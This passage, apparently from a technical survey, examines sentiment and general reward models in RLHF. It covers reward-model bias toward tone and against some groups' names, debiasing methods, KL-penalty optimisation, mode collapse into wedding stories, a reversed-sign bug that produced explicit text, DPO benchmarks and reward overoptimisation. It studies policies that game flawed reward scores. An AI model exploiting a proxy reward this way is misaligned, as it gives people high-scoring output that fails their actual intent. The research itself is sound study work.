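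The sentiment training may not have produced the correct signs. The baseline was a probe with random weights, not the same probe applied to the language model before that training, and Tigges and colleagues found that ordinary language models already separate positive words from negative ones. There is some better evidence that the features mattered. Switching off those that GPT-4 had identified as relevant lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, though it made no difference in the third. Overall, the study weakly supports the idea that a policy learns a rough division into good and bad words rather than the full scale it was trained on.

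### General reward models, scored word by word

Most public reward models were trained on labelers' judgements of overall quality, helpfulness or harmlessness rather than sentiment. Researchers can't use these models to study what a model learns from sentiment labels, but they can test whether the models reward positive language when nobody intended them to.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They then compared the scores with lists of words that experts had rated for sentiment.

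Scores rose as words became more positive, and in eight of the ten models they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. These models so distinguish "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "terrible". The researchers suggest this may be partly because people are asked which response is better, never which is worse. One small Gemma model scored "miraculous" above "miracle", even though only the noun answers the question.

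A positive word is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so asking for the worst thing ever was a more informative test. Negative words then received higher scores than positive ones, and on average the scores rose or fell more steeply among negative words. Only five of the ten models showed this reversal individually, but it is still good evidence that these models respond to whether a word suits the question and don't simply reward positive words.

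The small Gemma model gave high scores to longer answers that called the question subjective, especially when the question was about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues think this might reflect a general avoidance of negative language, even where it would be appropriate. The best answers to the "worst" question also scored lower than the best answers to the "greatest" question, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because scores learned from comparisons don't share a zero point across prompts.

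On the website EloEverything, about 12,500 volunteers ranked thousands of things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. They ranked the universe first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. Five of the ten models ranked "unconditional love" first. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, but the gap suggests that these models favour emotional words more than many people do.

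### The base model breaks ties

In the exclamation-mark example, the labels fitted two explanations equally well, and the network's existing features determined which one it learned. Something similar seems to determine which positive words a reward model scores highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama with reward models built on Gemma. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom", while a Gemma-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, gave its highest scores to variations of "love".

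The pattern held across ten models and 54 versions of the question. In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were about relationships with other people and none were about individual achievement. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement. Before any reward training, the probabilities that the original language models gave to the same words differed in the same way. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

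All these words are positive, so labels that reward positive text give the reward model little basis for preferring one over another. A reward model trained on 5,000 sentiment labels would probably depend even more on its base model, because it has fewer labels to override what it inherited. Testing this would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train two reward models on the same sentiment comparisons, one from each base model, and compare which happy continuations they prefer.

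### Group bias in sentiment scores

Names can also become spurious features. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 entries to a competition on measuring emotion in tweets. They wrote 8,640 short sentences from 11 templates so that they could change only the person in a sentence. A fair system should give the same score to "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" and "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking."

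Of the 36 systems that predicted how positive a text was, 29 gave consistently higher scores to sentences with European American names, 4 did the same for sentences with African American names, and 3 showed no significant difference. For gender, 22 systems gave higher scores to sentences about women, 9 gave higher scores to sentences about men, and 5 showed no difference. Most of the systems without a significant bias performed poorly on the main task.

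The average differences were small, below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair of sentences about a woman and a man differed by 0.34. A gap of 0.03 hardly matters to a company counting complaints, but it matters more if the score is used as a reward, because a policy could raise its reward on every story just by changing the characters' names.

Part of the bias came from the labelled tweets. A simple baseline that used only the words in those tweets also showed some bias, but its score differences between the two groups of names varied by less than 0.002, compared with up to 0.15 for other systems. This suggests that much of the bias came from other sources, such as the emotion dictionaries and pretrained networks that many teams added. Kiritchenko and Mohammad do not settle on a cause, since the learning method can also strengthen or hide a bias in the data.

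The general reward models that Christian and colleagues tested in 2025 had a more severe problem. One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question. The EloEverything volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, but the reward models ranked that item around 6,600th on average.

In the small Gemma model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, so the model apparently penalises any mention of the group. Negative sentiment alone doesn't explain this, because a name the model had learned as a bad word should score well as an answer to the "worst thing" question. The researchers suspect that labelers rejected many hateful responses that named these groups, and that the reward model learned to penalise the names along with the hate, but they couldn't check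 this without the training data.

### Regression and rewriting

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines how much positive tone in full responses affects a reward model's score. It studies a model that the OpenAssistant project trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 marked each text for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the reward when the others stay the same.

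Harmlessness had the largest effect, adding 2.09 points. Positive sentiment was also among the features the model rewarded most, although the HH-RLHF data was meant to teach only helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier version of the model, not trained on HH-RLHF, penalised harmlessness by 0.85 points and rewarded eloquence by 1.40 points, compared with 0.81 after the training. So the training shifted the reward towards the intended qualities.

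The reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version agreed with the human choice and the later version didn't. Some of the disagreements probably came from label errors. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time where both versions disagreed with it, compared with 86% where both agreed with it. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how often sentiment misled the model.

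A regression also can't prove that tone causes the higher reward, since positive responses may be better in ways that the 19 features don't measure. Revel and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The researchers then checked which changes predicted new errors, meaning pairs that the reward model judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it.

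Of the five features tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen text became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected text became more positive. (The paper's description of the second figure uses the word "chosen", but the coefficient is for the rejected text, which also makes more sense.) These effects are small. Raising the odds by a factor of 1.13 would increase a 10% rate of new errors to about 11.2%.

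### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a text, it usually changes more than it was told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it changes the sentiment of a text. If the reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, the rewritten text will score higher for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

One solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a negative review full of typos scores −1.0. Rewriting it as positive also removes the typos, and the result scores 0.5. Rewriting that version as negative, still without typos, gives a score of 0. The two rewrites differ by 0.5 points, which is the effect of sentiment. The original and the first rewrite differ by 1.5 points because that comparison also includes the 1 point gained by removing the typos.

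Comparing average rewards can mislead in the same way. If the negative texts in a dataset happen to be sloppier, even a reward model that ignores sentiment will give them lower scores on average. Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice recovers the true effect of sentiment on reward if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from sentiment.

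The first condition could easily fail for sentiment. If the rewriter adds exclamation marks whenever it makes a text happier and removes them whenever it makes one sadder, their effect won't cancel out, and the method will count it as part of the effect of sentiment. Someone still has to check the rewrites. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie" but kept the reviewer's remark about giving it a 2 instead of a 1.

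### Is it a mistake to reward tone?

Many people want a pleasant tone. Someone who asks for help after losing a job will probably prefer kind advice to the same advice given curtly, and it would be odd to call that preference an error. Revel and colleagues list sentiment among the "spoiler features", which developers didn't intend the model to learn, but that classification was their decision rather than a finding. If the labelers preferred friendlier responses, a reward model that ignored friendliness would predict their choices less well. When labelers are asked to choose the happiest continuation, tone is what the model is meant to learn.

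A reward model still makes a mistake if it rewards tone more than people do, or where they don't want it. One could measure this by writing four answers to the same question: correct and warm, correct and flat, wrong and warm, wrong and flat. Suppose people prefer the warm answer 60% of the time when both answers are correct, and the correct answer 90% of the time when the tone is the same. In log odds, warmth is worth 0.41 to them and correctness 2.20, so warmth counts for about a fifth as much. If the reward model gives 1.5 points for warmth and 2.0 for correctness, it overvalues warmth relative to correctness about fourfold. Comparing ratios makes the result independent of the scale of the scores.

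The difference would be clearest when tone and quality conflict. If the two preferences add up, people would choose the flat, correct answer over the warm, wrong one about 86% of the time. The reward model would give the correct answer only a 62% chance of being chosen. Developers could run the same test on prompts where cheerfulness is out of place, such as a request for a funeral poem.

Several recent methods try to remove unwanted features from reward models, and they differ mainly in what the developer has to specify. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from a list of spurious features, finds the neurons whose activity follows each one most closely, and cancels their effect on the score. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) address biases including length, discrimination and sycophancy in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning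 with Guarantees*. They prove that the intended factors can be recovered without measuring the spurious ones, under their assumptions about how the data arises. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's internal features into those that should affect the score and those that shouldn't, and reports that this makes the score much less sensitive to length and flattery.

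*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. A language model lists the qualities a good answer should have and writes pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. It also writes pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, which the reward model is trained to score as ties. The method improved average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by up to 5.4%.

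Adding pairs with the same words but different punctuation, and labeling them as ties, would work well for the exclamation-mark problem. Warmth is harder to handle because people may prefer the warmer of two equally good answers. If they do so 60% of the time, a tie label is wrong, and training on it would remove something they want. A developer would first need human comparisons to measure the preference, and could then train the reward model to match the 60% rate.

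## What happens when a language model is optimised for a sentiment score

A flawed reward model does limited harm if developers only use it to sort existing texts. Training a policy on its score is riskier because it makes high-scoring texts more common, including kinds that the reference model almost never produced. How much more common they become depends mainly on the KL penalty.

### The penalised score and its optimum

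As in the 2019 experiment, each continuation earns the penalised score r − β ln(π/ρ), where π and ρ are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Written out in full, the policy with the highest possible average is

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

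The formula above holds because every continuation has the same penalised score, c, at the optimum. If one had a higher penalised score than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the average, so the policy wouldn't be optimal. Solving r − β ln(π/ρ) = c for π gives π = ρ × e^((r−c)/β), which is the formula with c = β ln Z.

This result is older than RLHF. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about text and e^(r/β) as evidence. The optimum is then the reference model updated on evidence that the text should be happy, and a smaller β makes that evidence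 stronger.

### How a rare ending takes over

Suppose that one kind of ending, a wedding party, has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and a score of 8, while all other endings score 0. The optimal policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Factor e^(8/β) | Share of wedding endings | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.01 nats |
| 2 | 55 | 5% | 0.16 nats |
| 1 | 2,981 | 75% | 4.6 nats |
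| 0.5 | 8.9 million | 99.99% | 6.9 nats |

The share of stories that end in a wedding rises abruptly as β falls, because β sits inside an exponent. The log odds of a wedding are −6.9 + 8/β, so weddings make up half of all endings when β is about 1.16. A developer who tried a β of 4 and then 2 would see little wrong, but at a β of 1, three quarters of the stories would end in a wedding.

A theme could also stay rare for much of a single training run and then quickly spread to most of the text. A batch of 1,024 continuations, the size used in 2019, would contain about one wedding at first. Once training has doubled the probability of a wedding, a batch would contain about two, so the push towards weddings would get stronger.

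Weddings come to dominate at a lower β if other happy endings also score well. Suppose that 5% of the reference model's endings are happy but don't involve a wedding, and that these score 7. At a β of 1, the optimal policy writes these endings 93% of the time and weddings only 5% of the time. At 0.25, weddings reach 52%, and at 0.1 they exceed 99%. As β falls, the policy first favours happy endings in general and then narrows to weddings, which score only one point higher.

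The KL divergence can stay low even when a model's outputs narrow this much. If the reference model ends one text in 1,000 with a wedding, making every text end that way produces a divergence of only 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task, which is enough to give every continuation a theme that the reference model produces once in 22,000 texts. Seven of their nine printed samples contain smiles, which looks like a mild case of the same narrowing.

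### Gibberish without a KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies on the score of their Amazon review classifier without any KL penalty. For every excerpt printed in the paper, one policy produced the same continuation: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The excerpts included one in which somebody wonders whether a man could have missed a flight on a plane that exploded.

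Repetition is mathematically expected because, without a penalty, a policy gets the highest average score by always producing the single highest-scoring text. Any variety lowers the average. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, although people would still not want a model that could only write one text, however good.

Another policy was trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many continuations. The target was 30 nats, which over 24 tokens is like choosing among three or four equally likely tokens each time. The text became more varied, with names such as Liam and Chloe and the phrase "Love this ride instantly", but it was still gibberish. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that assigns every string of tokens the same probability, so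 it does not favour English.

Both policies reached an average score of about +8, which means the classifier gave their text a 99.97% probability of being positive. "Love this ride" could come from a positive bicycle review. The classifier's training data had no labelled examples of word strings that nobody would write.

A KL penalty strongly discourages such text. Suppose each of the 24 tokens has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model. The log ratio for a policy that always writes this text is then 24 × 9.2, or about 221 nats. A gain of 8 points in score outweighs the penalty only if β is below 0.036, whereas always writing a wedding is worthwhile if β is below 1.16. As β falls, a policy will therefore probably become monotonous long before it becomes incoherent. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that a KL penalty does not solve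 the problem if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough.

### The wedding parties

The wedding example comes from a second-hand account of a real policy. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, and introduces it with the words "something like this". While Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally overoptimised a GPT policy against a positive-sentiment reward model. Whatever the prompt, the policy's text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually sensible, but at least once the policy inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

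The post gives no β, KL divergence or model size, and no samples. The team had tried only prompts from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the behaviour further. Janus also corrected the post's main premise, that OpenAI had used RLHF to train a different model, text-davinci-002. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, but it is another reason to treat the post as an illustration rather than a measurement. The texts were probably longer than the 24-token continuations from 2019, which left little room to move from a police station to a wedding.

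The model probably settled on weddings because a sentiment score partly measures how certain the reward model is that a text is positive. A promotion can make a character anxious and a family reunion can end in a quarrel, but almost everyone would call a wedding party happy. The same ending also scores well after any prompt, because the score depends on the mood of the text and not on whether it answers a request. A reward model for helpfulness would give a wedding party a low score as an answer to a question about tax. And since the reward model scores each story separately, repeating the ending across stories doesn't lower the score.

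Janus suggests that the section break may be an example of power-seeking, because it frees the policy from the constraints of the story so far. The KL penalty offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the reference model is in the middle of a funeral scene and gives a smooth transition to a wedding a probability of one in a million. It gives a section break a probability of one in 200, and the new story after the break has a one in 100 chance of being about a wedding. Reaching a wedding through a section break then has a probability of one in 20,000, which is 50 times that of the smooth transition. If both routes get the same score, the optimal policy will use the break 50 times as often.

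Both explanations predict more section breaks when the prompt can't easily lead to a wedding, so that pattern wouldn't distinguish between them. Janus also predicts that breaks become more common with further optimisation. Under the formula, that should happen only if the new story scores higher than the smooth transition. It might, because it leaves the funeral behind. Researchers could check this by training policies at several values of β and comparing the scores of the two kinds of story.

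### Does the penalty preserve variety?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak, the policy that best meets the objective has little variety, whatever algorithm the developers use. For any two texts, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by e^(difference in score/β), where β is the penalty's weight. At a β of 0.001, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies the ratio by about 22,000 in favour of the higher-scoring text.

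The two positions are compatible, because Korbak and colleagues mostly compare having a penalty with having none, while GX-Chen and colleagues show how little a very small penalty does. For sentiment, the second point seems more relevant in practice, because most developers already use a penalty and must choose its size.

By the same ratio, two texts with equal scores keep their original relative probabilities at every β, so the variety among them survives. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives unacceptable texts a probability of zero and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Suppose 20% of a model's endings are happy, and weddings, all of them happy, make up 0.1% of all endings. Removing the gloomy and neutral endings raises the share of weddings to only 0.5%. A reward that only distinguishes happy from unhappy text should therefore be much less likely to produce endless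 weddings than one that keeps rising with the classifier's confidence.

In practice, even this kind of reward can reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't represent the ideal mixture of acceptable texts exactly. A policy that always repeats one acceptable text still receives the full reward, and with a small β, training tends towards such policies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can only counteract. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a theme receives less reward the more often the policy uses it.

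GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good texts that the reference model rarely writes. For example, if a story about a rescued dog also scored 8 but was ten times rarer than a wedding story, a model at the ordinary optimum would write ten wedding stories for every dog story. Adding β ln 10 to the dog story's reward (2.3 points when β is 1) would make the two equally common. They report that their method improved diversity and quality in language models and in models that design molecules. Someone must still decide which texts count as good, and a sentiment score with the flaws described earlier would be a poor basis for that decision.

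### The reversed sign

In another accident at OpenAI, a bug introduced while Ziegler and colleagues were reorganising their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish. Reversing the whole expression r − β ln(π/ρ) gives −r + β ln(π/ρ), which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper's account is brief, but the result makes sense if the penalty's sign changed twice, once on its own and once with the whole reward:

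−( r + β ln(π/ρ) ) = −r − β ln(π/ρ)

The two changes cancel out for the penalty, so it works normally and only the score is reversed. The optimum becomes ρ × e^(−r/β), which favours fluent text with the lowest possible score.

The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the prompt was, because the labelers' instructions told them to treat such text as strongly negative. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a training run that was going wrong, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

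The accident showed that explicit text ranked below sad text on the "happiness" scale. The way labelers compared texts helps explain this. A sad continuation wins whenever the other three are sadder, which keeps its score from falling too far. An explicit continuation should lose every time, so every comparison that includes one lowers its score further. A developer who reversed a happiness score to get melancholy fiction could therefore get explicit text instead.

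This wouldn't show up in normal training, because a policy trained to raise its score moves away from the lowest-scoring texts. An easy check would be to generate a few thousand ordinary continuations and read the lowest-scoring ones as well as the highest.

### Comparing the three failures

The three policies failed in different ways:

| Policy | Natural language | Variety | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
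| No KL penalty | Lost | Lost, or reduced to varied gibberish | A high classifier score |
| Wedding parties | Mostly kept | Lost | Happy text, as intended |
| Reversed sign | Kept | Reduced to one kind of content | The opposite of what the researchers wanted |

These failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. A reader can spot gibberish from a single sample, but has to see several stories that end in a wedding before the problem becomes obvious, because any one of them looks fine. When the sign of the reward was reversed, any labeler could see something was wrong, but the training statistics may have looked normal, since the policy was earning more of the reward it was given while staying close to natural language.

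Better optimisation wouldn't have helped in any of these cases, because it would only have brought the policies closer to the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. The policy without a penalty and the one with the reversed sign had the wrong target, and the wedding policy probably did too, although its settings are unknown.

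### The IMDB test of Direct Preference Optimization

To test how well an algorithm reaches its target, researchers need to know the reward exactly. They did in the film-review test in *Direct Preference Optimization*, because the sentiment classifier that chose between the training texts also served as the true reward. The researchers first trained GPT-2-large, which is about the same size as OpenAI's 2019 model, on IMDB film reviews, then gave it the beginnings of reviews to continue.

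DPO itself comes from rearranging the formula for the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β ln( π_opt(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so subtracting one score from another cancels it. In the wedding example with a β of 1, the log ratio is 6.62 for weddings and −1.38 for other endings. These differ by 8, as do the scores. DPO can therefore use log ratios in place of a reward model's scores.

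The researchers trained DPO with four values of β between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. After every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward each method achieves at a given divergence, which is a fairer comparison than reward alone.

DPO outperformed PPO even when PPO had the classifier's own scores. The researchers attribute this to PPO's updates, which can be very noisy unless PPO subtracts a good estimate of β ln Z for each prompt, whereas DPO doesn't need that estimate. This explanation is plausible, but the test didn't isolate it. The researchers tried two versions of PPO with the true reward, one off the shelf and one with normalised rewards and further tuning, so the result doesn't depend on a single careless implementation. But it comes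 from a small model and the PPO code of 2023, so it doesn't establish that DPO is better in general.

The test also can't show whether people would like the reviews. It defines the classifier's score as the true reward, so gibberish that the classifier gave a 99.97% probability of being positive would count as nearly perfect. Only its very high KL divergence would reveal the problem.

Later researchers have kept using the test, and DPO no longer has the best results. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced two variants of DPO that control the KL divergence token by token. Both achieved higher reward than DPO at the same divergence, and the second did better than the first.

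*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) adjusts a trained model's internal activations while it generates text. On 2,048 test prompts, a DPO model had an average reward of 0.86 out of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.018 nats per token. Adjustments at one strength raised the reward to between 0.92 and 0.96, but also raised the divergence to between 0.024 and 0.043 nats. DPO had therefore not maximised the reward, but the results don't show a better trade-off, because every gain came with a larger departure from the reference model. Adjusting the activations only while the model processed the prompt had much less effect.

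Other papers have adapted the test to different questions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to compare loss functions found with a language model's help. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies which comparisons are most worth labelling, and trains on only 175 of them, chosen from 1,000 prompts. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), the classifier's log odds determine only the probability that a text wins, under the Bradley-Terry model, so the less positive text sometimes wins. This is closer to how people label than the original test, in which the text the classifier scores as more positive always wins.

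Rewards from these papers are hard to compare because the papers convert the classifier's output into a score differently. Some use log odds and others use a number between 0 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives a text 1 plus the probability of "positive" if the classifier labels it positive, and 1 minus the probability of "negative" otherwise. The reward therefore jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at the boundary between the two labels and can rise by only another 0.5 above it.

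Whether the reward is a probability or log odds also affects how strongly a policy narrows to one theme. Suppose a neutral text has a 50% probability of being positive, a cheerful text 95% and a text about a wedding 99.97%. With the probability as the reward and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the cheerful text against the neutral one by about 90. Log odds with a β of 0.65 have about the same effect. But the probability reward multiplies the odds of the wedding text against the cheerful one by only 1.6, while log odds multiply them by more than 2,000.

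## Overfitting to a small label set, and what it costs the policy

A policy can end up writing about weddings endlessly even if the reward model has fitted its labels correctly. With a small label set, the reward model can also give wrong scores, because a large network can memorise individual judgements, including mistaken ones.

### A pair with only one label

Suppose ten people compare continuations A and B of the same excerpt, and six prefer A. If d is A's lead in score, the Bradley-Terry loss for the ten labels together is

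−6 ln σ(d) − 4 ln σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 0.6, so the lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A lead of 3 points would raise the loss from 6.7 to 12.5, because the four labels for B would add much more to it.

In a typical training set, though, each pair has one label, so no opposing label limits the lead. The loss is then −ln σ(d), which falls from 0.31 at a lead of 1 point to 0.05 at 3 points and 0.00005 at 10 points, but never reaches a minimum. If training could move the two scores freely, the lead would keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates, so ten times as much training would add about 2.3 points.

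A reward model can also overfit to a wrong label. Suppose a labeler means to choose a rescue at sea but clicks on a drowning by mistake. Training reduces the loss by raising the drowning's score above the rescue's. After enough passes over the data, the drowning's lead can be far larger than it would have been if ten judges had labeled the pair and disagreed.

In practice the reward model can't score each text fully independently, because raising one text's score also raises the scores of texts with similar embeddings. If one label wrongly ranks a drowning above a rescue, many labels that rank rescues higher will counteract it. But the 2019 reward model had 774 million parameters, or about 155,000 for each of its 5,000 labels, which is more than enough to fit a label through some detail that no other text shares. Unusual texts are the most likely to keep a wrong score. If only one labelled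 continuation has an undertaker telling jokes, no other label corrects its score.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 wins that single comparison with a probability of 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the best-fitting score for option 3 is infinitely high, because option 3 won the only comparison it appears in. A policy trained on these scores with a weak enough KL penalty would then always choose option 3 and earn a true reward of 0, while choosing at random would earn 0.33 on average.

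### One pass or several

The usual protection is to stop training early. The 2019 reward models, for example, saw each label only once. Zhu and colleagues show why this works in their simplified setting. If all scores start out equal, the first update changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 would win about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2 and lose the other 269. After its single loss to option 3, its net total would be about +461, compared with +1 for option 3, so it would still rank first.

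The drawback is that the score then depends on how often labelers saw an option as well as how good it is. An option with 600 wins and 400 losses would outrank one with 50 wins and no losses.

With more passes over the training data, rare labels gain influence. To test this on text, the researchers took responses from HH-RLHF and had a reward model with 6 billion parameters relabel them. They drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response was sometimes labeled as preferred. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes, when their loss on new labels started to rise.

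Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass, every label becomes a mixture of its old value and the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × predicted probability

In the language experiments, w was 0.7. Suppose a label records that A beat B, so its value is 1, and after one pass the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, and A's best-fitting lead is now 0.94 instead of infinity. If the model gives A only a 30% chance, the new label is 0.51, which is practically a tie. Ordinary label smoothing assumes the same chance of error for every label, whereas this method mostly weakens the labels that the rest of the data contradicts. Developers still have to stop training, because in the paper's mathematical analysis a pair with mixed labels would drift to a tie if training continued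 forever.

With smoothing, the loss on new labels kept falling until training converged. Zhu and colleagues then trained policies against the version of each reward model that had the lowest loss on held-back labels. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model overoptimised within a few thousand steps, while the gold reward kept rising for the one trained against the smoothed model. Stopping reward model training at the best point therefore did not protect the policy by itself. The policy had only 125 million parameters, and the label errors were random. The researchers acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overoptimisation. Smoothing wouldn't remove a habit that most labelers share, because the reward model would predict that habit too.

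In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tried several times, without success, to use a single network as both reward model and policy. They hoped that policy training would improve the reward model and keep it strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it, and that sharing computation would save time. But they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million generated texts for the policy, a ratio of 1 to 33. With 5,000 labels, it would have been 1 to 400. To keep the network good at both tasks, they had to go through the labels many times, and the reward model overfitted.

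Extra passes over the same labels are also a poor substitute for more labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), training for four passes instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while using four times as many labels raised it substantially. The extra passes did no harm, probably because the labels contained no errors to memorise.

### How wrong scores spread through a policy's text

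Reward errors that average to zero still harm a policy, because training makes it produce overrated texts more often. Suppose three continuations are equally good and equally probable under the reference model, but the reward model scores one 2 points too high, one correctly and one 2 points too low. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the optimal policy would write the overrated text 98% of the time, and its average score would rise by almost 2 points without any improvement in quality. With a weight of 2, it would write the overrated text 67% of the time.

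When quality does vary, only part of a high score is real. If true quality and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected share is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

With equal variances, a text that scores 3 points above average is 1.5 points better than average. If the errors are half as large, it is 2.4 points better.

This kind of error makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues point out that a decline requires something more, such as errors that grow as the policy's texts become less like the labelled ones.

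More labels on the reference model's text would not fully solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, training produces the best approximation for the texts labelers saw, which may be a poor one for the texts the policy writes later.

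Testing a reward model on held-out labels won't show how much this overfitting matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, at three sizes. Models of the same size for the same task differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and for training on the labels. On a chatbot task, the largest models correctly predicted 69.2% of held-out preferences on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

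### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy while recording the gold reward.

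The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger b means an earlier decline. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.16 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the gold reward has fallen to 0.93. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions remained accurate when they tested it with up to 60,000.

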